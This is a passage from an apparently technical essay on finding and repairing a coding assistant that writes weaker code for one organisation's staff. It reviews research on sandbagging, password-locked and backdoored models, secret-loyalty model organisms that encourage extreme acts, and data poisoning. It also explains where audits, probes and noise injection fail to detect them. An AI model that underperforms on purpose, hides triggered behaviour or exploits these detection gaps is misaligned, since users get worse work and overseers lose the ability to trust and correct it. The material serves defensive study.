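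which means that the repaired model answers a prompt with the trigger as the old model answered it without the trigger. Its behaviour on ordinary prompts should stay the same. That last condition can be looser for a coding assistant, because nobody minds if ordinary answers improve. The score with the cue has to reach the score without it, and the score without it must not fall.

### Training two copies

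1. Collect programming tasks with good answers, and set aside other tasks for testing.
2. Make two copies of the assistant's weights, and keep the original.
3. Train the ordinary copy on the tasks and answers as they are.
4. Train the cued copy on the same tasks and answers, with the line about organisation X added to the prompts. Keep the order of the examples, the learning rate and the number of steps the same.
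5. Give the test tasks to the original and to both copies, in five versions: without a cue, with a neutral cue, with the wording used in training, with new wordings, and with the names of employers that the training data left out.

With 400 test tasks, this comes to 6,000 answers. A program can grade them if the tasks have automatic tests.

*Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) calls the training in step 4 "overwrite supervised fine-tuning". This training raises the probability of the clean answer when the prompt contains the trigger. A common alternative lowers the probability of the bad answer, but that wouldn't teach the assistant what to write instead of a weak program. It could write another weak one, since there are many ways to do so.

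The best evidence for step 4 comes from Huang and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in a model that uses tools, then trained it on examples that contained the trigger and a harmless response. The malicious action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs, and its rate fell to 1 or 2% in the other three. The researchers tried two kinds of harmless response. In one, the model just did the user's task, and its success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points after this training. In the other, it announced that it had seen the trigger, refused the malicious instruction and carried on. Models trained this second way stopped the malicious action but still announced the trigger every time. Good answers for organisation X should therefore solve the task without mentioning the employer, because mentioning it teaches the assistant to keep reacting to it.

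Success in 37 of 40 runs is a reason to try cued demonstrations on the assistant, but it doesn't predict how well they will work, because weak work may be harder to train away than a malicious action.

The ordinary copy shows what would have happened anyway. Bouger and colleagues included such a control to check whether clean training alone would make their backdoors fade, and the backdoors persisted. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless code generation did remove backdoors, even though nothing in the new data contradicted the trigger. One possible reason is that the backdoor had little in common with the harmless data. Another is the strict measure of success. A model that has to reproduce a long sequence exactly fails after one wrong character, so a backdoor can count as removed while much of it remains. Because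 the results are mixed, it makes sense to train the ordinary copy rather than guess how it would turn out.

### Who writes the answers, and how many

The developer can train the assistant on the correct programs it writes when the cue is absent. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, did something similar with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the model to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant addition the same way it responded to the prompt without it. The additions included leading questions, which can make a model agree with the user, and text meant to get round its refusals. Training on the model's own responses reduced both problems. They argue that it also avoids the harm caused by training on an older model's outdated answers. An employer's name is as irrelevant to a sorting function as a leading question is to a fact,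 so the method should carry over fairly easily.

The assistant might learn something new from a stronger model's answers, but using them makes benign uplift more likely, which complicates the comparison. Taylor and colleagues also point out that models that reason at length often develop their own style of reasoning, which training on another model's answers could disrupt.

The most useful correct answers for training come from tasks that the assistant fails when the cue is present. In the earlier test, the assistant solved 320 of 400 tasks without the cue, but it failed 64 of those when the cue was present. If the training tasks are similar, about a fifth of its correct answers come from such tasks, and the rest mostly train it to do what it already does. The developer can therefore run each training task several times with and without the cue and give more weight to tasks where the results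 differ. Both copies should get the same selection.

The right number of demonstrations is harder to settle. One was often enough for the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, and Bouger and colleagues used only about 200 texts with the trigger. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a set-up with 100 training prompts and 100 different test requests. In training, a teacher model sees a harmful request in plain form and a student model sees the same request in disguise. A few hundred demonstrations therefore seem a reasonable start for the assistant, whose fault may follow a more complicated rule than a planted fault does. They should cover the programming languages and kinds of work that staff at X use, because the repair may not extend to work left out of the training. The developer could train on 50, 100,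 200 and 400 demonstrations in turn. If the gap is still shrinking between 200 and 400, more are worth collecting.

Long answers are better than short ones, as the slow recovery on MMLU suggested. The programs should also include the error handling and tests that weak work might omit. If the demonstrations are bare solutions that just pass, the assistant could learn to give staff at X the same kind of work.

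### How long to train

Taylor and colleagues trained each model on a single demonstration for 64 passes. They adjusted the learning rate by hand so that the model mastered the demonstrated question about halfway through training. They saved versions after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 passes, and kept the one whose test score had risen most.

The developer needs far fewer passes with hundreds of demonstrations. With 512, two passes match the longest runs that Greenblatt and colleagues used on small sets.

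Keeping the version with the best test score makes a repair look better than it is. On 400 tasks with a true score of 80%, chance alone gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02,$$

or 2 percentage points. If five saved versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of them would on average appear 2.3 points better than it really was. The errors partly overlap when all five versions face the same tasks, so the real figure is smaller, but it could still turn a gap of 3 points into a gap of 1. The developer can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of tasks and measuring the gap on another. The same rule should decide when to stop training each copy.

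### Mixing in other identities

If every training prompt names organisation X, the assistant might learn to do its best work only for X. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a finding by Riché and Warncke that training with a fixed prompt can make both wanted and unwanted behaviour depend on features of that prompt. In one version of the paper's method, the clean examples come with various wrong passwords, so the good behaviour doesn't depend on any single phrase.

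For the assistant, a third of the prompts could name X in various wordings, a third could name other employers, and a third could name none. These proportions are a guess, and they matter less than keeping all the answers at the same quality, so that the employer's name doesn't help the model predict the answer. Lamerton and Roger's near misses helped a model to tell the users who fitted its trigger from those who didn't, but their examples paired different users with different behaviour. This mixture pairs all users with the same behaviour, which reduces the risk of teaching the model a similar distinction.

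The mixture makes the comparison less exact because the cued copy also learns to handle an extra line at the top of the prompt. A third copy, trained with the names of invented firms but never with X, would show how much of the improvement comes from learning to handle that line. This requires one more training run.

Some employers should appear only in the test, to check whether the training carries over to them. Huang and colleagues give a rough idea of how well it might. They planted two to four backdoors in the same model and trained against one known trigger at a time, which brought the success rate of another backdoor below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. The eight failures were not spread evenly, and training against a trigger based on network addresses helped least against the other backdoors. A developer who tested only one or two other employers could easily miss such an exception.

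### Why a rise in the score is not enough

A rise in the score could be benign uplift, which Taylor and colleagues ran into during their auditing game. The percentages below come from training on one demonstration of the tested task:

| Model | Test | Before | After | Rise | Ability the password could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab (harmless) | GPQA Diamond, science questions | 55 | 65 | 10 | None, as it had no password |
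| Llama-3.1-8B (harmless reference) | BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | 61 | 71 | 10 | None |
| Llama-3.3-70B (the original of Oak) | Capture the flag | 57 | 63 | 6 | None |
| Oak (locked) | Capture the flag | 28 | about 63 | about 35 | 13 |

Baobab's 10-point rise misled the blue team, which kept its estimate of a 90% chance that the model was underperforming on science questions. The team trusted the method less because it saw the same rise in Llama-3.1-8B, which it knew was harmless.

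Results from another harmless model, Yew, suggest that these rises are erratic. The red team made Yew by inserting 300 layers into Llama-3.1-8B that pass their input on unchanged, so the two models computed the same thing before training. On programming tasks, training on one demonstration raised Llama-3.1-8B from 39% to 47% but left Yew at 40%. The learning rates differed, the demonstrations may have differed, and training could have changed Yew's extra layers. The 8-point difference in improvement is still a good reason to train the assistant's copies in the same way and to repeat each run with a different random order of examples.

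Oak's results show that even a large and real improvement can be misleading. Its score rose 35 points after fine-tuning, but the harmless model it was made from also gained 6. The remaining 29 points are more than twice the gain from giving Oak its password. Most of the difference presumably comes from fine-tuning repairing damage done by the red team's training.

It would have helped to test the trained Oak with its password too. If it had again scored 63%, its score would have risen by 35 points without the password (from 28%) and by 22 points with it (from 41%). The 13-point difference between these gains is exactly what the password had added before training. General improvement and repaired damage raise both scores, so they largely cancel out in this difference.

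### Comparing the rises with and without the cue

The same subtraction works for the coding assistant. Write $S_0$ for a score before training and $S_1$ for the score after it. The excess rise is the amount by which the score with the cue rises more than the score without it:

$$\text{excess} = \big[S_1(T \text{ with } c) - S_0(T \text{ with } c)\big] - \big[S_1(T) - S_0(T)\big] = \text{gap}_0(c) - \text{gap}_1(c)$$

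It equals the fall in the user gap. With invented results, the comparison looks like this:

| Model | Without the cue | With the cue | Gap | Rise without the cue | Rise with the cue | Excess rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 68 | 12 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary copy | 82 | 70 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cued copy | 82 | 81 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 11 |

Staff at organisation X get slightly better programs from the ordinary copy than from the original model, but they are still as far behind other users as before. With the cued copy, their programs score 13 points higher than with the original. Two of those points are benign uplift, which all users receive, and the other 11 are the repair. The two copies differ only in their training prompts, so the 11 points come from including the cue in the training data.

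*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) judges training meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, in a similar way. It measures how often a model gives an answer when the prompt pushes it towards that answer, then subtracts how often the model gives the same answer to a clean prompt. It also reports the model's accuracy on MMLU to check whether the training has damaged other abilities.

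That second check matters for the assistant too. Suppose training lowered the score without the cue from 80% to 70% and raised the score with the cue from 68% to 69%. The gap would again be 1 point and the excess rise 11 points, but 10 of those 11 points would come from making the assistant worse for everyone else.

General improvement can also shrink a gap. If training halved everyone's failures, the score without the cue would go from 80% to 90% and the score with it from 68% to 84%. The gap would fall from 12 points to 6, although staff at X would still see 60% more failures than other users. Points are a poor measure here because a score near 100% has little room to rise. Taylor and colleagues ran into this when they compared the effects of different prompts, and used odds ratios alongside plain differences. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures, so 80% gives odds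 of $80/20 = 4$. The ratio of the odds without the cue to the odds with it is

$$\frac{80/20}{68/32} = 1.88 \ \text{(before)}, \qquad \frac{90/10}{84/16} = 1.71 \ \text{(failures halved)}, \qquad \frac{82/18}{81/19} = 1.07 \ \text{(cued copy)}.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. By this measure, halving the failures barely changes the disadvantage, but the disadvantage nearly disappears in the cued copy. Checking the ordinary copy's gap gives the same warning without calculating odds, because general improvement would shrink that gap too.

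The remaining gap of 1 point is also uncertain. Suppose that the cued copy solves 22 of the 400 test tasks only without the cue and 18 only with it. McNemar's statistic is then $(22-18)^2/40 = 0.4$, far below the threshold of 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. This doesn't prove that the gap has closed, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about $-2$ to 4 points. With only 50 tasks and the same share of differing results, the interval would extend to nearly 10 points. The developer should decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable, say 3 points, and then run enough tasks for the whole interval to lie below it.

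### False clearances

A false clearance is a test result that makes a faulty repair look sound. These invented scores show three ways for the cued copy to pass a simple test:

| Test | Sound repair | Repair tied to one wording | Repair of short work only | Gap closed by damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, no cue | 82 | 82 | 82 | 70 |
| Short tasks, wording used in training | 81 | 81 | 81 | 69 |
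| Short tasks, new wording | 81 | 73 | 81 | 69 |
| Long tasks, no cue | 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Long tasks, wording used in training | 59 | 59 | 45 | 44 |

All four columns have a gap of 1 point on short tasks with the wording used in training. The other rows tell them apart.

The easiest mistake is to test only without the cue, because standard tests don't mention the user's employer. On those tests, the ordinary copy's rise from 80% to 82% would look like a success. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, with a system prompt telling each model that it was malicious and evil, to tie the bad behaviour to that prompt. The models behaved well with no system prompt, or with one calling them helpful and harmless, but misbehaved when told "You are evil". System prompts about writing code, even secure code, also brought back some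 of the misbehaviour. A report that gives no score with the cue is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning repaired the assistant.

**A repair may hold for only one wording.** After fine-tuning, the assistant may do good work when the prompt says "I work for organisation X" but weak work when X appears in a copyright notice. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on risky advice with an invented "quarantine" token in the system prompt. Bad behaviour often returned when they replaced the token with English synonyms or used it in a sentence that said the opposite. How often this happened varied widely between training runs. These tests measured how a fault carries over to new wordings, and a repair might carry over more or less well. Still, they suggest that a sentence's meaning is a poor guide to how the model will respond to it. A gap that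 reopens with a new wording, in any of several training runs, is a sign of this problem.

**A repair that holds for short answers.** Small faults add up over long work. Suppose that a task consists of steps that must all succeed, and that each step succeeds 99.5% of the time without the cue and 99% with it. Over 10 steps, the assistant completes 95% of tasks without the cue and 90% with it. Over 100 steps it completes 61% and 37%:

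$$0.995^{100} - 0.99^{100} = 0.606 - 0.366 = 0.24$$

A gap of half a percentage point per step is too small to notice in a test of 400 single steps, but it becomes 24 points on the long task. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the assistant never corrects a mistake, so real gaps would probably grow more slowly. If the gap widens with task length, the training data need longer demonstrations.

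Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers behind the auditing game, note that all its tests had clear right answers and that open-ended work such as research might be harder to audit. Designing a large program might be harder to audit too. When nobody can score the work reliably, the developer can show a judge two answers to the same task, one written with the cue and one without, in random order and with the employer's name removed. If the judge prefers each kind about half the time, there may be no gap, or the judge may be unable to see it.

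Suppose that 20% of the answers for organisation X lack error handling that the other answers have. A judge who always noticed this, and chose at random between equally good answers, would prefer the answer written without the cue in 60% of pairs. A judge who noticed only a quarter of the time would prefer it in 52.5%. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so 52.5% could not be distinguished from an even split. The developer can check the judge by deleting the error handling from some good answers and counting how often the judge prefers the intact version. If the judge rarely notices the deletion, staff at X may still be getting weaker answers even when the judge's preferences split evenly.

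## What can be tried when the affected users are unknown

A developer can write cued demonstrations for organisation X only after learning that X is affected. Often nobody has complained, and the developer just suspects that some group of users gets weaker programs. The developer can then run the paired test on one candidate identity after another, or try methods that look for hidden underperformance in general.

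### Searching through 50 organisations

Suppose the developer lists 50 customers and gives the assistant 400 tasks under each name, plus the same tasks under a neutral cue. This takes 20,400 answers. If none of the names made any difference, two or three of them would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.95^{50} = 0.92.$$

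The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.001, and McNemar's statistic has to exceed 10.8 instead of 3.84. The model scored 10 points lower with Organisation X's name than with the neutral cue. If it solved 60 tasks only with the neutral cue and 20 only with X's name, the statistic is 20, so the difference would still be significant.

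A smaller gap is much easier to miss. Suppose that another customer, organisation Z, has a true gap of 6 points, with about 52 tasks solved only under the neutral cue and 28 only under Z's name:

| Number of tests | Statistic needed | Chance of finding Z's gap with 400 tasks | Tasks needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 76% | about 440 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 27% | about 950 |
| 1,000 | 16.4 | 8% | about 1,330 |

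The last row covers a developer who tries each name in four wordings and on five kinds of task. Both can matter, since different forms of a cue can produce different gaps, and Oak underperformed on only one kind of task. If the fault appears only when two traits occur together, as it seemed to in Claude 3 Opus, the number of tests grows again. Combining 50 employers with 20 countries, four wordings and five kinds of task gives 20,000 tests, or 8 million answers at 400 tasks per test.

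Searching in two stages reduces this work. The developer first runs 400 tasks per name with the lenient 5% threshold, which leaves about three names, and then tests only those on 1,000 new tasks, correcting for three tests instead of 50. This finds Z's gap about 74% of the time with roughly 24,400 answers. A single stage with 950 tasks per name needs about 48,000 answers for an 80% chance.

The blue team in the auditing game had the same difficulty when it looked for prompts to raise the models' scores. It tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, and Taylor and colleagues report that there were too many combinations of prompt, model and task to repeat each one often enough. Some unrelated prompts raised the harmless models' scores as much as the locked models' scores.

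Usage records can help developers choose which names to test. If one customer's staff reject the assistant's code unusually often, or keep repeating the same request, that customer should go near the top of the list. The staff may simply have harder tasks, so the paired test is still needed. Statistical methods also can't find an organisation that the developer never thought to include.

### Auditing a model for a secret loyalty

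One could also ask the model what its trigger is, or try to trick it into revealing it. Lamerton and Roger tested this on models they built from Qwen-2.5-Instruct at three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models encouraged certain users to commit extreme acts for a particular politician, which is harmful behaviour rather than poor work. In new conversations with the right kind of user and the right politician, they did this about 70% of the time at every size.

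They then audited the models with five static methods, meaning fixed prompts that don't adapt to the model's answers. The auditor asked directly about a secret loyalty, wrote the beginning of the model's answer, wrote the beginning of a supposedly private scratchpad, had the model continue plain text outside the chat format, or let it write the user's side of the conversation. Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level of prior knowledge:

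| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the kind of user that triggers the behaviour | 0% |
| The politician, but not the kind of user | 17% |
| Both | 33% |

Zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%, but the five methods together gave zero in 150 for each model, which lowers that limit to about 2%. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations and adapts to the replies, did no better in the first three rows. When it was given both the politician and the kind of user, it brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations with the three models. However, the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, so a high rate is weak evidence of such training unless it is compared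 with the rate for a model without it.

These results suggest that asking the coding assistant whether it treats some users worse would be useless. Reproducing the affected users' requests works better, but an auditor has to know enough about those users to do it. Lamerton and Roger consider a full search over politicians and kinds of user too expensive, because each combination needs perhaps 20 audits and a judge to read them. The coding assistant's developer can at least use a program to grade the answers. But the developer can't learn anything from a single failed program, whereas a single answer that encourages violence is alarming by itself.

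A comparison model gives some hope of a shorter search. Lamerton and Roger trained one 7-billion-weight model only on examples of the bad behaviour, leaving out the near misses in which a model should refuse. This model encouraged extreme acts on behalf of politicians other than the favoured one in 19 of 100 conversations, though errors by the judge suggest that the true figure is closer to 13. The behaviour appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician and in none of 11 about another, and it was most common for politicians who resembled the favoured one. The numbers per politician are small, but they are consistent with the model having learned to favour a type of politician.

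The coding assistant's fault may affect similar customers in the same way, so the developer could sort the 50 customers into ten groups by country and industry, test one or two from each, and then test everyone in the groups that show a gap. This search would miss a fault tied to a single company. The static methods also failed to detect the comparison model in the first three rows of the table, even though its behaviour had spread.

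### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, introduced a method that needs no guess about the trigger. It adds random numbers to a model's weights and measures the score again. Noise usually makes a model worse. But if something in the network is holding back good answers, the noise may disrupt that mechanism before it disrupts the ability itself, and the score goes up. With $\epsilon$ for the random numbers and $\sigma$ for their size, the improvement ratio is

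$$\xi = \frac{\max_\sigma\ \text{score}(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)}{\text{score}(\theta)}.$$

Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this on Cedar and Oak after the auditing game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. For the coding assistant, those ratios would raise 68% to 74% and 80% to 83%. The difference was statistically significant, but individual ratios varied by about 0.1, so one ratio couldn't show whether a model was underperforming. Taking the best of several noise levels also pushes the ratio above 1 even when noise has no real benefit. Models that were only instructed to underperform gave ratios of about 2, which suggests that noise disrupts an instruction more easily than a trained behavior.

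Noise did even worse in a later comparison. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) built locked versions of eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Noise recovered 0 to 3% of the hidden performance, while fine-tuning recovered at least 90%.

All of this concerns models that were underperforming during the test. The coding assistant already performs at its full ability on ordinary prompts, so noise can't uncover any hidden performance. Noise might accidentally trigger the weak work, but the developer couldn't tell the resulting drop from ordinary damage. Noise could help only with prompts that contain the cue, and the paired test already measures the gap on those prompts more directly.

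### Probes on internal activations

The blue team also used probes. It told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world, followed that instruction with true and false statements, and trained a simple classifier to tell the resulting activations apart. It then applied the classifier to the model's activations during the tests. Cedar's deception scores were clearly elevated across many tasks and fell when the model received its password.

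The probes also produced false alarms. The red team had trained the harmless model Baobab to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits raised its probe scores. Another harmless model, Maple, looked suspicious because the blue team had calibrated its probe on too few ordinary conversations. Oak's probe scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it had its password. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Before it could train the models, it recommended deploying only Cedar.

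More specialised tools had similar problems. Taylor and colleagues later trained probes on examples of deliberate underperformance. These probes responded to Cedar on some tasks but again missed Oak. The team also tried sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can often interpret. Some features related to errors and hedging were active in the locked models, but the most active feature in the original Llama model concerned refusing unethical requests, even though that model hadn't refused anything.

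Le and colleagues detected underperformance much better with a probe built from pairs of prompts, one that made the model underperform and one that didn't. A probe fitted to school science questions detected underperformance on questions about hazardous biology and hacking almost perfectly. But the same probe did no better than chance when they made the model underperform in a different way, for instance by instruction instead of training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* also cites research in which probes varied between models and generalised poorly across kinds of deception. This is a serious problem for the coding assistant, whose weak work may be accidental and involve nothing like deception.

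A probe measures only what is happening inside the model on the current prompt. For example, the locked behaviour was still in Cedar's weights, and its scores fell when it received the password. A probe run on ordinary test prompts would therefore probably miss the fault that affects organisation X.

Running the probe on real requests could work better, since staff at X supply the cue themselves. Suppose X sends 100 of every 100,000 requests, and the probe flags 5% of normal requests but 15% of X's. Only 15 of roughly 5,000 flagged requests come from X, so reading them at random would rarely turn up one of X's. But if the developer groups requests by customer, X will have 15 flags where 5 were expected, which is very unlikely to be chance, even with 50 customers to check. False alarms might also cluster by customer, because some companies' staff may write in a style that sets off the probe,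 so the developer would need to confirm any suspicion with the paired test.

### Editing the activations

A further approach changes the activations to see whether better work appears. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, tested a simple edit on three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights:

1. Run 40 questions twice, once in a condition where the model answers well and once in a condition where it underperforms.
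2. At each layer of the network, average the activations in each condition. The direction from the bad average to the good one is $v$, a list of numbers scaled to length 1.
3. Run the model in the bad condition, and at one layer replace the activations $h$ with

$$h + (t - h\cdot v)\,v,$$

where $t$ is the average value of $h \cdot v$ in the good condition. The edit sets the activations' position along one direction to its normal value and leaves everything else alone.

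The edit's effect depends on the layer where it is made. In the researchers' account, early layers put a signal to underperform along this direction, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. The next layers restore the signal if the edit comes too early, and the answer is already determined if it comes too late.

The edit recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs on models that underperformed because of an instruction, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The median recovery was 96%. It failed in all 15 runs on models with a more complicated lock, which retraining had spread across many layers. All the main tests used multiple-choice science questions, which a model answers with a single letter.

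One kind of lock in these experiments closely resembles the coding assistant's fault. Reinforcement learning had taught the models to answer correctly in ordinary conversations and wrongly when the prompt announced an evaluation. The tests used an announcement that hadn't appeared in training, so the models were responding to its meaning and not to a fixed phrase. The edit worked in 13 of 15 such runs. There is also some evidence that this kind of edit can work for programming. Le and colleagues applied a similar edit at several layers. It recovered at least 92% of the hidden performance in three models built for code, but only 39% in a general model, which also became worse at the work it had been doing well.

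In every case the experimenters knew how to produce both conditions. Le and colleagues say the hard part in practice is finding examples of a model's honest work. The developer of the coding assistant has the opposite problem. The developer can get good work from any ordinary prompt, but without the name of an affected organisation cannot produce the bad condition to compare it with, and so cannot calculate $v$.

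The method becomes more useful once the developer knows one affected organisation, X. Le and colleagues found the direction with two to five pairs of prompts. The developer could do the same for X, then run a few prompts naming each of the other 49 customers and check whether the activations shift the same way. This would take far less effort than generating and grading 400 programs for each name. The proposal is an inference from Le and colleagues' detection results, and it could find only organisations for which the model does worse work through the same internal mechanism as for X.

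### Inspecting the training data

The search can also start from the data that produced the model. Lamerton and Roger mixed their bad examples into ordinary conversations at three concentrations, and all three mixtures still produced the behaviour in 56 to 65% of the relevant conversations. They then gave another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 randomly chosen conversations from each mixture and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each would be as training data:

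| Share of bad examples in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually bad | Bad examples expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | about 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | about 3 |

The counts are tiny, but someone who checked each flagged conversation would have found a bad example in every mixture. Haiku was not told which politician or kind of user was involved.

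Inspecting the training data is the only one of these methods that could reveal a fault while it is inactive, because the data may contain the cue and the bad work together. However, weak programs would be much harder to spot than calls for violence. A program without error handling looks like thousands of others online, and becomes suspicious only if such programs keep appearing next to one company's name. The developer could collect all the training programs that mention each organisation and compare how many work, instead of rating examples separately. This is another search over names, but it needs no answers from the assistant, and the names come from the data, so the developer doesn't have to guess them.

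Sampling works badly when bad examples are rare. Lamerton and Roger cite Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. If those documents were in a collection of 100 million, a random sample of 100 would have about a one in 4,000 chance of including any of them. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker might plant a behaviour using harmless-looking examples. An accidental fault may leave no obvious examples either. If CrowdStrike's explanation of DeepSeek's weaker code is right, training on political positions affected programming, and an inspector looking for bad programs in the training data would find none. Many developers can't inspect the data at all, because they build on a model that another company trained.

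### Training on many names at once

The developer can also train the assistant without first identifying the affected users. Putting a different employer's name at the top of each demonstration takes little effort, so a set of several thousand could cover every customer and many other organisations. If X is one of 1,000 names, one demonstration in 1,000 contains its name. In the toy model with the sharp gate, that share was enough to make the repair far faster. If the assistant treats several organisations badly through a shared mechanism, demonstrations naming the others would also help X.

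This is an inference from the toy model and from the experiments in which removing one backdoor weakened others. The developer also has no gap to measure, so it cannot tell when to stop training or whether the training worked. Keeping a copy of the original weights would at least allow a later check. If staff at some organisation complain, the developer could run the paired test on both versions with that organisation's name.
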